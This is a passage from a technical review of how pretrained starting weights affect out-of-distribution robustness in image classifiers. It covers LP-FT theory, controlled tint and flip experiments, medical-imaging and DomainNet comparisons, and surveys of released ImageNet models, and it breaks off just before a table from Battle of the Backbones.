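Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and solves 0.6v = 3 for the last-layer weight *v*. The solution, v = 5, is also right for the second input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 starts with a prediction that is too low, so it raises both *v* and the feature's first coefficient, *b₁*, until their product is 3. With infinitely small steps, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 0.36. Combining this with vb₁ = 3 gives v ≈ 1.68 and b₁ ≈ 1.78.

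| Method | Last-layer weight | Feature | Prediction at (1, 0), correct answer 3 | Prediction at (0, 1), correct answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 5 | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 3 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.68 | 1.78x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 3 | 1.34 |

Both methods fit the training point perfectly. Fine-tuning fails on the second input because its last layer no longer matches the part of the feature that stayed the same.

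Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

- *c* is the cosine of the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from training.
- *φ* measures how badly the starting last layer *v₀* matches the ideal one *v**, with φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|.
- *ε* is the error in the pretrained features.
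- *w** is the correct overall set of weights, (3, 4) in the example.
- *σ* is the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ] over the test inputs, and is positive only if they vary in every direction.

In the example, c = 0.8, φ = 25, ‖w*‖ = 5 and ε = 0. With σ = 1, the bound is 0.56, and the actual value at the end of fine-tuning is 2.66. The bound applies throughout training, so stopping fine-tuning early can't reduce the error to zero, as linear probing does. However, the bound is loose: a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so √k alone would divide the main term by about 45. If the pretrained features are poor, ε can make the bound negative, in which case it guarantees nothing.

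Kumar and colleagues also prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the lower in-distribution error when the features are slightly wrong, because it can adjust them to fit the training distribution, whereas a new last layer cannot fully correct them.

Their model and Theorem 4.1 both imply that the training data determine a fully fine-tuned model's predictions on inputs inside the training subspace. Outside it, the starting weights in logistic regression still contribute exactly what they did before training, whereas in the two-layer model the pretrained features survive in the new directions but the last layer may weight them wrongly. The benefit of good starting weights therefore also depends on how fine-tuning changes the model.

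Kumar and colleagues suggest that the good features that the theory assumes could come from pretraining on data that cover both the training and the test distribution. In a domain-generalisation benchmark, such pretraining would be a form of test-information leakage.

### Linear probing before fine-tuning

In the bound, *φ* depends on the last layer's starting weights. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the last layer first by linear probing and then fine-tuning the whole network, a method they call LP-FT. If the last layer already fits the pretrained features, fine-tuning has smaller errors to correct, so the features should change less. Earlier researchers had used the same two steps, but not to improve robustness.

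In the example, linear probing sets the last-layer weight to 5, which reduces the training error to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The formal proof covers only cases like this one, where the pretrained features are perfect and linear probing alone would do just as well. Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on the error of LP-FT for imperfect features, so the case for using it in practice depends on experiments.

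### The 2022 experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten test sets, choosing learning rates and stopping times by accuracy on held-out in-distribution images. For the four test sets where ImageNet was the training task, they started a ViT-B/16 from CLIP weights. For the other six, they started a ResNet-50 from CLIP weights or from self-supervised weights (MoCo-v2 or a version of MoCo trained on satellite images). None of these networks started from the supervised ImageNet-1K weights that DomainBed uses.

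The table gives OOD accuracy. The ImageNet row averages four test sets, and its LP-FT figure follows from the published average over all ten.

| Training data | Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | STL, a similar dataset | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of its test set | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
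| Entity-30 (30 broad classes such as "fruit") | other subtypes of the classes | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 (17 animal classes) | other subtypes of the classes | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet sketches | real, painting, clipart | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW, North America | FMoW, Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
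| **Average of all ten** | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Average in-distribution accuracy was 85.1% for fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. Compared with fine-tuning, linear probing was about 2 points less accurate in-distribution but about 7 points more accurate OOD, and LP-FT was nearly 10 points more accurate OOD. Kumar and colleagues report that both fine-tuning and linear probing beat training from scratch, so distortion did not cancel all the benefit of pretraining.

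Three test sets account for much of the average gap of 7 points. Linear probing outscored fine-tuning by 24.2 points on DomainNet, 18.2 on ImageNet-R and 17.9 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier networks misclassified them. The median gap over the ten sets was 4.5 points. DomainNet also doesn't fit the theory neatly, because linear probing scored higher on the familiar sketches too, by 89.4% to 84.5%. Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because the training set was small, at about 20,000 images. Within DomainNet, the gap was widest on real photographs, where fine-tuning scored 55.3% and linear probing 87.2%. Linear probing can also beat fine-tuning on the DomainBed datasets, which matters for tests of overlap with the pretraining data.

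Fine-tuning beat linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, two test sets that closely resemble their training data, as the theory predicts for small shifts. The results also depended on the quality of the features. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2 on Living-17 with a MoCo-v1 network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning beat linear probing out of distribution, by 71% to 66%.

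Choosing the learning rate and stopping time by OOD test accuracy raised fine-tuning's accuracy to only 61.3%, below the 67.1% that linear probing reached under the same rule. Overfitting that early stopping could prevent therefore does not fully explain fine-tuning's lower accuracy.

A second check measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of Living-17 images. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the in-distribution features. In the linear model, features in directions absent from the training data do not move. Real OOD images share many directions with the training images, so some movement is compatible with the theory, but the sharp split between changed and unchanged features is largely absent. LP-FT moved both in-distribution and OOD features about 20 times less than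 fine-tuning did, which is stronger evidence that the starting last layer matters.

### Nonlinear networks and later theory

Neither linear analysis includes the nonlinear units of a real network. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that random batches, normalisation layers and changing learning rates also make real training much more complicated than simple gradient flow. Small models can explain how an effect arises, but not how large it will be in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on PACS.

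*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies a diagonal linear network. Each input number passes through its own weights, one in each layer, and the product of those weights determines the input's coefficient. Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues reset the network so that every coefficient is zero. Resetting logistic regression this way would erase all trace of pretraining, but the diagonal network keeps its pretrained first-layer weights, which make some coefficients easier to learn than others.

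Training selects the solution with the smallest total penalty among all those that fit the fine-tuning data exactly. The penalty depends on three properties of the weights: their random size before pretraining (*c*), the balance between the layers before pretraining (*λ*) and the starting size of the new last layer (*γ*). With c = 0.1, λ = 0 and γ = 0, the penalty on a very small coefficient is about 5.5 times as large for an input that pretraining ignored as for an input with a pretrained coefficient of 1. Raising γ² to 10 reduces this ratio to about 1.2, so a last layer with large starting weights can nearly erase the preference for pretrained features.

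Someone who downloads finished ImageNet weights can choose *γ*, but not *c* or *λ*. Anguita and colleagues found that the same quantities affected generalisation in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Their theory covers new data from the fine-tuning distribution, so it does not directly predict OOD accuracy.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026) challenge LP-FT more sharply in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, concluding that it only delays the distortion of pretrained features. In their model, the correct answer is a sum of several nonlinear units, and pretraining has found all but one of them. Linear probing can't supply the missing unit, so it partly compensates through the last-layer weights of the known ones. When fine-tuning begins to learn the missing unit, those weights have to change again, and the pretrained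 features change with them.

Their simulation had 20 known units, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well in the first epochs but then got worse, ending with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. Two other methods preserved the features and had much lower test loss, but needed more epochs. One trains the last layer much faster than the backbone, and the other, L2-SP, penalises movement away from the pretrained weights. On Living-17, however, Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT did better than both explicit regularisation and a higher learning rate for the last layer.

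The findings conflict less than they seem to. The proof for LP-FT assumed that no feature was missing, and Kumar and colleagues stopped training based on validation accuracy, which may have ended it before the late decline. Boursier and Flammarion's simulation also draws its test data from the training distribution. It casts doubt on whether LP-FT gives lasting protection against distortion, but it does not contradict the OOD gains reported in 2022.

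Boursier and Flammarion also prove that pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed, which matters for small benchmarks. In the limit where the last layer trains infinitely faster than the backbone, the number needed to learn the missing unit grows with the input dimension *d* but not with the number *m* of units already known. Learning all the units from scratch requires a number that grows at least as fast as *m* times *d*. Good starting weights can therefore make a solution learnable from a dataset that would otherwise be too small, as well as speed up training. The proof assumes that the pretrained units are exactly right and at right angles to one another, and that *d* is large compared with *m*². ImageNet features are unlikely to meet these assumptions for cartoons or tissue slides.

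Other recent papers differ on how well LP-FT works in practice. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) extends the linear theory to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It reports that performance on DomainNet tended to drop more when features were more distorted, and that LP-FT consistently beat the standard alternatives. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found LP-FT generally ineffective for large pretrained vision transformers, including OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models, when target training data were limited. *FACT* (2026), which is about choosing images to label for fine-tuning, uses Kumar and colleagues' argument to favour linear probing alone in most such cases, but acknowledges that the linear analysis is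 a simplification.

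## Controlled experiments on starting weights

The direct way to measure the effect of starting weights is to train a network twice on the same images, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones, and test both on shifted data. For a fair comparison, the network with random weights needs enough training, because it has to learn everything from the benchmark's images. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2019) found that in some settings pretraining gave no advantage once the network with random weights had trained for long enough, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note. A short training schedule can make pretrained weights look more useful than they are.

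### Four artificial shifts of ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used altered versions of ImageNet to test their rule of thumb that pretraining helps with out-of-support inputs but does not correct biases in the training data. Because they made the alterations themselves, they knew which kind of shift each one produced.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Kind | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
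|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour tied to their class, half a random colour | all have a random colour | in-support | near zero |
| Label frequency | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | the proportions are reversed | in-support | near zero |
| Unseen tint | no tint | all have a random colour | out-of-support | substantial |
| Flip | upright | flipped top to bottom | out-of-support | substantial |

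A tinted pixel is 75% its original colour and 25% the tint. If every class had its own distinct colour, a classifier that used only the tint could correctly classify about half the in-distribution images and almost none of the shifted ones. The shift is still in-support, because the training set also contains images of every class in random colours.

For each shift, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that splits images into 32 × 32-pixel patches, from scratch for 100 epochs. To save computation, they fitted the line of zero effective robustness to checkpoints of this one network from between epochs 50 and 85, instead of to many finished models. *Accuracy on the Line* had found that such checkpoints often fall on the same line as separately trained models.

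They then fine-tuned two pretrained ViT-B/32 networks for eight epochs: CLIP, and AugReg from a 2021 study of augmentation and regularisation in vision transformers. They tried six learning rates and kept the one with the best in-distribution accuracy. Neither linear probing before fine-tuning (LP-FT) nor setting the last layer from CLIP's written class descriptions gave more effective robustness than ordinary fine-tuning on the two in-support shifts. Pretraining may still have raised accuracy on the shifted images. Effective robustness doesn't count such a gain if in-distribution accuracy rose to match.

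Changing the strength of the bias made little difference, except that the pretrained networks showed higher effective robustness when 90% of the training images, instead of 50%, had the colour of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that randomly tinted images were so rare at 90% that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that the pretrained networks learned more from the few there were. Tu and colleagues reported the same pattern in language models in 2020. A strong enough bias in the training data can therefore have the same effect as missing data, which makes the boundary between the two kinds of shift gradual.

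The near-zero result also depends on thorough fine-tuning. CLIP kept substantial effective robustness, even on the spurious tint, when it started from its written class descriptions and trained with a low learning rate or for only a few epochs. But these settings generally gave lower accuracy on both test sets, so someone selecting for in-distribution accuracy would not have chosen them.

The from-scratch network trained for more than ten times as many epochs as the pretrained ones were fine-tuned. Undertraining would also distort this comparison less than a comparison of plain accuracy, because it tends to lower in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy together, which moves a network along the line. A more serious risk is that the fine-tuned networks were more accurate in-distribution than any of the checkpoints. The predictions would then be extrapolated beyond the from-scratch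 checkpoints used to fit the line.

This design cannot test ImageNet-1K weights because ImageNet is the training task. Researchers could test them by making the same four alterations to a different dataset, such as the photographs in DomainNet, and comparing ImageNet-1K weights with random ones on that dataset.

### Satellite images from later years

Real distribution shifts often combine new conditions with biased training data. In FMoW, the satellite dataset from WILDS, the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017. Models also tend to do badly on regions with few training images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in the lowest-scoring region, so their results reflected both the later years and the uneven regional data.

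They compared two remedies, pretraining and deep feature reweighting. For pretraining, they took a CLIP ResNet-50 and trained it by LP-FT, with eight epochs of linear probing and 16 of fine-tuning. Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, trains a network in the usual way and then retrains only the last layer on data in which every group, here every region, has equal weight.

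The baseline consisted of 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch on between 25% and 100% of the training images. Networks given all the images trained for 64 epochs, and those given fewer trained for proportionally more, so all had a similar number of updates.

Pretraining and reweighting each gave some effective robustness, and together they gave more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the two remedies fixed the same errors. Over 64 repetitions, they identified the test images that the baseline often got wrong and a network with one or both remedies got right. Pretraining and reweighting fixed errors on mostly different images, and the combination fixed most of the errors that either one fixed. This is better evidence for two separate causes of failure than the accuracies alone, since two remedies for the same problem could also produce a larger gain together.

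The division was less clear in a similar test on CIFAR-10. In the training set, 80% of the images had a tint tied to their class. The test images all had random tints and a black border six pixels wide. Randomly tinting the training images was the remedy for the bias, and a CLIP ResNet-50 was again the remedy for the unfamiliar border. Their corrections overlapped more than on FMoW, possibly because every test image had both problems, but each remedy still corrected many images that the other did not. Combining them gave the highest OOD accuracy but not the highest effective robustness.

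The FMoW experiment may not fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of balancing the regions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer on the benchmark's OOD validation images, so part of the gain from reweighting could come from seeing shifted images rather than from balancing the regions. CLIP's ResNet-50 also differs in design from the standard one, so the measured effect of pretraining includes the effect of a change in architecture. Using ImageNet-1K weights for the standard ResNet-50 would have avoided this second problem.

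### Sixty-four portraits

If pretraining supplies general visual features but leaves biases in place, a small training set without the bias might be enough to produce a robust classifier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea by classifying hair as blond or not blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour. They measured robustness as the lowest accuracy among four groups: blond women, other women, blond men and other men.

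A CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on the full dataset had very little effective robustness compared with networks trained from scratch. This agrees with the result for the spurious tint, although here the bias was already in the data.

The researchers then built training sets of only 64 images. Each set contained 32 portraits of women and an edited copy of each, in which an image-editing model had changed blond hair to brown or black, or other hair to blond. A mask limited the change to the hair, because the model also tended to alter skin tone and eye colour. The blond and non-blond images therefore had the same distribution of ages, hairstyles and facial features. CLIP networks fine-tuned on these sets had high accuracy and high effective robustness, averaged over 64 random sets.

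Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also had high effective robustness, but they were much less accurate, even with many more images. Removing the bias therefore accounted for much of the robustness, and pretraining made useful accuracy possible with so little data. CLIP also did better on men than expected from its accuracy on women, although none of the 64 training images showed a man.

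The from-scratch networks trained on the edited images for 512 epochs. When the training set had fewer than 512 images, each batch contained the whole set, so each epoch was a single update. For the smallest sets, 512 updates may well be too few. Networks trained on larger sets received more updates and still had lower accuracy, so short training is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

ImageNet-1K weights would probably not do as well with 64 images. CLIP learned from captions, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues set its last layer from the words "blond" and "non-blond" before fine-tuning, so it may already have been able to recognise blond hair. The 1,000 ImageNet labels don't include hair colours, so a network starting from ImageNet-1K weights would have to learn the distinction from the portraits.

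### Biases that come with the weights

In the experiments above, the bias was in the fine-tuning data. The starting weights can also be biased, which Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it, a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in an image, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was not particularly sensitive to them.

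The logistic-regression result in Theorem 4.1 suggests how this can happen. If tennis balls are absent from the fine-tuning images, nothing in training changes how the network responds to them, so the response from pretraining remains. That response is harmless unless the test images contain tennis balls, in which case the pretrained network would be the less robust of the two, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out.

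Training length is less of a concern in this comparison than in most others, because training the from-scratch network longer on images without tennis balls would not normally make it sensitive to tennis balls.

Unlike the results with CLIP and AugReg, this finding is about ImageNet weights themselves. It shows that the weights can make a network more sensitive to something irrelevant, but not how often this lowers a benchmark score. On PACS or DomainNet, an unwanted response to some ImageNet object would reduce OOD accuracy only if the object was common enough in the test domain. A gain on other images could hide the loss in the average.

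### Changing the pretraining data

Other experiments keep pretraining but change the images used for it. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, testing robustness on camera-trap pictures from iWildCam. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, cite that work for the view that CLIP generalises better because its training data is larger and more diverse. They tried to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety.

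Harun and colleagues use "OOD generalisation" to mean transfer to new classes, whereas domain-generalisation benchmarks measure how well a classifier recognises the same classes in an unfamiliar domain. They trained a network on one dataset, froze it, and trained linear probes on labelled examples from other datasets, such as flowers, birds or aircraft. The experiment therefore measures how reusable the pretrained features are.

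They were interested in the tunnel effect, a pattern in which the features become more useful for other datasets up to a certain layer and then less useful in the layers after it. The later layers appear to compress the features in a way that suits the pretraining classes. One of their measures compares two probes:

OOD performance retained = 100 × (accuracy with the features just before the last layer) / (accuracy with the best layer's features)

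If the best layer gives 60% accuracy on a bird dataset and the features just before the last layer give 45%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. This measure is relative, so a network with poor features in every layer could score 100%. For this reason, Harun and colleagues used a second measure, the product of the above-chance accuracies on the pretraining dataset and the new one.

The main experiment had 64 networks. Of these, 52 were pretrained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the other 12 on the small images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The experiment included 8,604 probes. Random crops and flips during pretraining raised the average OOD performance retained from 64.3% to 78.4%. An 11-layer VGG network retained 89.2%, compared with 69.4% for a 17-layer version. Raising the image size from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels had only a small effect on OOD performance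 retained but a large effect on the second measure.

Harun and colleagues tested the effects of class variety and image quantity separately. They first divided a fixed total of 10,000 pretraining images among 10, 50 or 100 classes, and found that using more classes greatly reduced the tunnel effect. They then kept 100 classes and increased the images per class from 100 to 700, which had a relatively small effect.

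ImageNet-1K does well by these criteria, with 1,000 classes and images large enough for training at 224 × 224 pixels. Harun and colleagues also examined eight public backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K, some with labels and some without. The two ResNet-50s, one supervised and one self-supervised, showed a weak tunnel effect, and the other six showed none. DomainBed uses a supervised ResNet-50, so its final features may be slightly less reusable than those of an earlier layer. However, these probes leave the later layers frozen, while fine-tuning can change them.

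The main experiments do not include probes on randomly initialized networks. These experiments can show which properties of a pretraining dataset produce more reusable features, but not how much ImageNet-1K weights add to OOD accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Medical images

Medical images look very different from ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet weights may not help with them at all. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) compared ImageNet-1K and random starting weights on four retinal imaging tasks. One task used OCT scans, which are greyscale cross-sections, and the other three used colour photographs of the back of the eye.

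Each pair in the table compares the same architecture trained from ImageNet-pretrained weights and from random weights. The glaucoma figure for random weights is derived from the published difference of 19.9 points.

| Task | Images in dataset | Network | ImageNet-1K weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories on OCT scans | 24,000 | ViT-base | 96.9% | 88.0% |
| Severity of diabetic macular oedema | 2,264 | SwinV2-tiny | 99.2% | 79.0% |
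| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | ViT-base | 65.8% | 41.8% |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | SwinV2-tiny | 69.6% | 55.6% |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | SwinV2-tiny | 93.2% | 73.3% |

The gain also depended on the architecture. For macular oedema, SwinV2-tiny, a vision transformer, gained 20.3 points, while ConvNeXtV2-tiny, a convolutional network of similar size, gained 4.2. Isztl and colleagues also report average gains of 5.2 to 18.4 points for the four tasks. Those averages are harder to interpret because the pretrained group includes networks that were pretrained on data other than ImageNet-1K and have no from-scratch counterpart.

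All the networks trained for 100 epochs, but the number of updates differed widely between tasks. With a batch size of 256, 100 epochs on the macular-oedema dataset come to fewer than 900 updates, which is very few for a transformer with random weights. Short training is a less convincing explanation on the retinopathy dataset, where the limit is about 56,000 updates and the gap for ViT-base was still 24 points. The lack of random augmentation could also help explain the gap, since it leaves a network with random weights more likely to overfit.

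The scores in these experiments are the best validation accuracies reached during training. The validation images come from the same datasets as the training images, so the scores do not measure robustness to a distribution shift. In-distribution and OOD accuracy are usually correlated, which suggests that some of the gain would carry over to another hospital or camera, but that would not amount to effective robustness. Even this carryover is uncertain, because scores on Camelyon17 are unstable.

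Isztl and colleagues also tested RETFound models, which have 303 million parameters and were pretrained on retinal images. The best RETFound model beat ImageNet weights only on retinopathy, by 71.2% to 69.6%, although it was 11 times the size of SwinV2-tiny. Each configuration appears to have been run only once, so this difference could be due to chance.

Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, started a ResNet-50 or a small vision transformer from random or ImageNet-1K weights, then added a stage of self-supervised pretraining on medical images before training a linear probe. They tested eight self-supervised methods on 11 datasets. Even after the extra pretraining, starting from ImageNet-1K weights consistently gave higher accuracy than starting from random weights on test images from the same dataset. The advantage was particularly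 clear when only 1% or 10% of the labels were available.

Bundele and colleagues also compared supervised ImageNet-1K weights with self-supervised ones, using four of the methods. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). However, the 95% confidence interval, from −0.19 to 0.70 standard deviations, includes both zero and a fairly large difference, so the result does not show that the two are equivalent.

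### ImageNet weights and network size on DomainNet

Muralidharan, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Helps When Capacity Allows*, compared supervised ImageNet-1K weights with random weights on shifted images from DomainNet. They were interested in networks small enough for microcontrollers. They reduced the width and depth of two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3-small, in steps, and pretrained every version themselves on ImageNet for 32 epochs.

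The paper describes training with ERM on one DomainNet domain and testing on the others, the reverse of the usual leave-one-domain-out arrangement. The table gives average OOD accuracy for the EfficientNet series. The parameter counts are for the backbone in the paper's object-detection experiments.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on ImageNet | DomainNet, ImageNet-1K weights | DomainNet, random weights | Difference (points) |
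|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 3.6 million | 67.3% | 39.4% | 29.5% | +10.0 |
| B-1 | 1.45 million | 63.5% | 35.0% | 26.6% | +8.4 |
| B-2 | 501,000 | 55.4% | 26.0% | 21.6% | +4.4 |
| B-3 | 219,000 | 46.1% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 0.0 |
| B-4 | 64,000 | 35.4% | 9.3% | 11.0% | −1.7 |
| B-5 | 43,000 | 31.6% | 6.8% | 9.3% | −2.5 |
| B-6 | 28,000 | 25.9% | 4.9% | 7.1% | −2.2 |
| B-7 | 17,000 | 21.0% | 3.4% | 5.2% | −1.8 |

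Smaller networks gained less from pretraining. In the EfficientNet series, the gain disappeared at about 219,000 parameters, and below that, random weights did slightly better. In the MobileNetV3 series, the gain fell from 6.2 points for the largest network to 3.0 for one with 118,000 parameters and 1.8 for one with 76,000, and was about zero for the two smallest. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine where the benefit ends. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the gain was strongly related to the width of the last convolutional layer, which supplies the classifier's features.

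They attribute the pattern to capacity, arguing that a very small network cannot hold enough useful features from pretraining. But the quality of the starting weights fell along with network size, which could also explain the pattern. B0 reached 67.3% on ImageNet and B-7 only 21.0%, so the smallest networks started from weights that were poor even for their original task. Pretraining the small networks for longer, or training them to imitate a larger one, could help separate the two explanations.

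The DomainNet figures have no error bars, which matters most for the small negative differences. Detection results from the same paper show how large the variation can be. When trained on ordinary colour images and tested on finding people in infrared images, B-6 had a detection score of 49.0 out of 100 with random weights and 40.3 with ImageNet weights, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 5.0 points. Pretraining still helped in some tests of small networks. B-7 detectors trained on one set of colour images and tested on another scored 7.1 with ImageNet weights and 0.3 with random ones.

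Muralidharan and colleagues used the default ERM settings from an earlier domain-generalisation paper for DomainNet and don't state the number of steps, so it is hard to judge whether the from-scratch networks trained for long enough. Settings designed for fine-tuning would put random weights at a disadvantage, and B0 probably has more to gain from extra training than B-7. The 10-point gain for B0 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. In their infrared experiments, pretrained networks from B-3 to B-7 reached their best scores with about half the training images, while the from-scratch versions needed all of them.

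Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to a test of the starting weights used in DomainBed, because it compares supervised ImageNet-1K weights with random weights on the same architectures and uses real changes of domain. But it measures plain OOD accuracy, so the gain for B0 could come entirely from better recognition of the DomainNet classes in general, with no effective robustness. Researchers would need the in-distribution accuracies to find out. They would also have to test a larger network, since a ResNet-50 has about seven times as many parameters as B0 and the gain was still growing at the top of the EfficientNet series.

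## Comparisons across released pretrained models

Training every network twice, as Muralidharan and colleagues did, limits a study to a few small architectures. Comparing pretrained networks that other groups have released takes much less compute and lets researchers test models that few university groups could afford to pretrain. However, released networks usually differ in several ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference caused a gap in OOD accuracy.

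### The linear accuracy trend

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on many shifted test sets and found that a model's accuracy on the standard test set largely predicted its accuracy on natural shifts. A year later, *Accuracy on the Line* reported the same pattern for variants of CIFAR-10, satellite images and camera-trap pictures. The linear relationship held across different architectures, settings and training methods.

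Under this trend, most improvements in image classification raise OOD accuracy by a predictable amount. A better architecture tends to raise standard and OOD accuracy together but seldom puts a model above the trend line. Taori and colleagues found that the main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. This put some models above the line on several test sets, though it was far from closing the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. Surveys of pretrained models examine when extra pretraining produces such effective robustness.

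### A survey of 133 ImageNet models

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 78 models trained from scratch and 55 pretrained models from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of trained networks. The pretrained models included ResNets, ConvNeXts (modernised convolutional networks) and vision transformers, and covered both supervised and CLIP pretraining.

Some of the pretrained models were far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch, but on ImageNet-V2, the new test set that imitates the original, none of the 55 models had an effective robustness above 1.80 percentage points. The largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

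This negative result on ImageNet-V2 is stronger because it comes from 55 pretrained networks with different architectures, datasets and objectives. A single network's failure to gain robustness could much more plausibly be due to its architecture or training recipe.

### Dividing the test sets by likeness to ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the two test sets differed because sketches require extrapolation and ImageNet-V2 mostly does not. To test this on natural images, they divided each shifted test set into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet (in-support) and images that could not (out-of-support).

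They could not measure directly how probable an image was under the ImageNet distribution. Instead, they fine-tuned a large CLIP network to tell 100,000 ImageNet images from those of the shifted test set, and calibrated its outputs so that they could serve as probabilities. For an image *x*, these give the density ratio

p_ImageNet(x) / p_shifted(x) = [P(ImageNet | x) / P(shifted | x)] · [P(shifted) / P(ImageNet)]

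The last factor corrects for the different numbers of images in the two sets. An image counted as in-support if the ratio was at least 0.2, so an out-of-support image was more than five times as likely under the shifted distribution as under ImageNet. With 100,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, the correction factor is 0.1, and an image counts as in-support if the classifier gives it at least a two-thirds probability of coming from ImageNet. Each image's ratio came from a classifier that had not been trained on that image.

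| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | In-support share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | 19.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | 2.0% |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained models had much higher average effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones. On ImageNet-V2, average effective robustness was very low for both groups. This agrees with the results for artificial tints and flips in the controlled experiments.

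The out-of-support images were also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To account for this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured each image's difficulty as the share of 77 baseline models that misclassified it, and reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. After reweighting, effective robustness on the out-of-support images fell but was still far higher than on the in-support images of ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

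The split contains only 162 in-support sketches, which weakens the evidence. With so few images, the standard error of a single model's accuracy can be as high as 3.9 percentage points. Averaging over 55 models doesn't remove this error because they all classify the same images, although some of it cancels in comparisons with baseline models tested on those images. The researchers left out ObjectNet, another shifted test set, because it had fewer than 50 in-support images.

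The method also assigned 81% of ImageNet-V2 to the out-of-support group, although the in-support and out-of-support images are hard to tell apart by eye. A strong classifier can detect slight traces of how people compiled a dataset, and these do not necessarily make an image harder to recognise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops on ImageNet-V2 because it contains more difficult images, in which case better extrapolation would not help much. An image can therefore be out-of-support by this measure without posing the kind of problem that pretraining solves.

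They consider nearly all domain-generalisation tasks to be out-of-support. On their account, pretraining should be able to help on PACS or DomainNet, but the survey does not test this, because ImageNet is the training task for all its models.

### A check with a second set of models

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared released networks on many tasks and published their accuracies on ImageNet and its shifted versions. These accuracies allow a small, independent check of the survey. Four of the networks, a ResNet-50, a ResNet-101, a ViT-Base and a ConvNeXt-Base, were trained only on ImageNet-1K with labels. The last two columns below show effective robustness in percentage points, calculated for this report from a line fitted to those four networks on the probit scale. The values are rounded because four models make a rough baseline.

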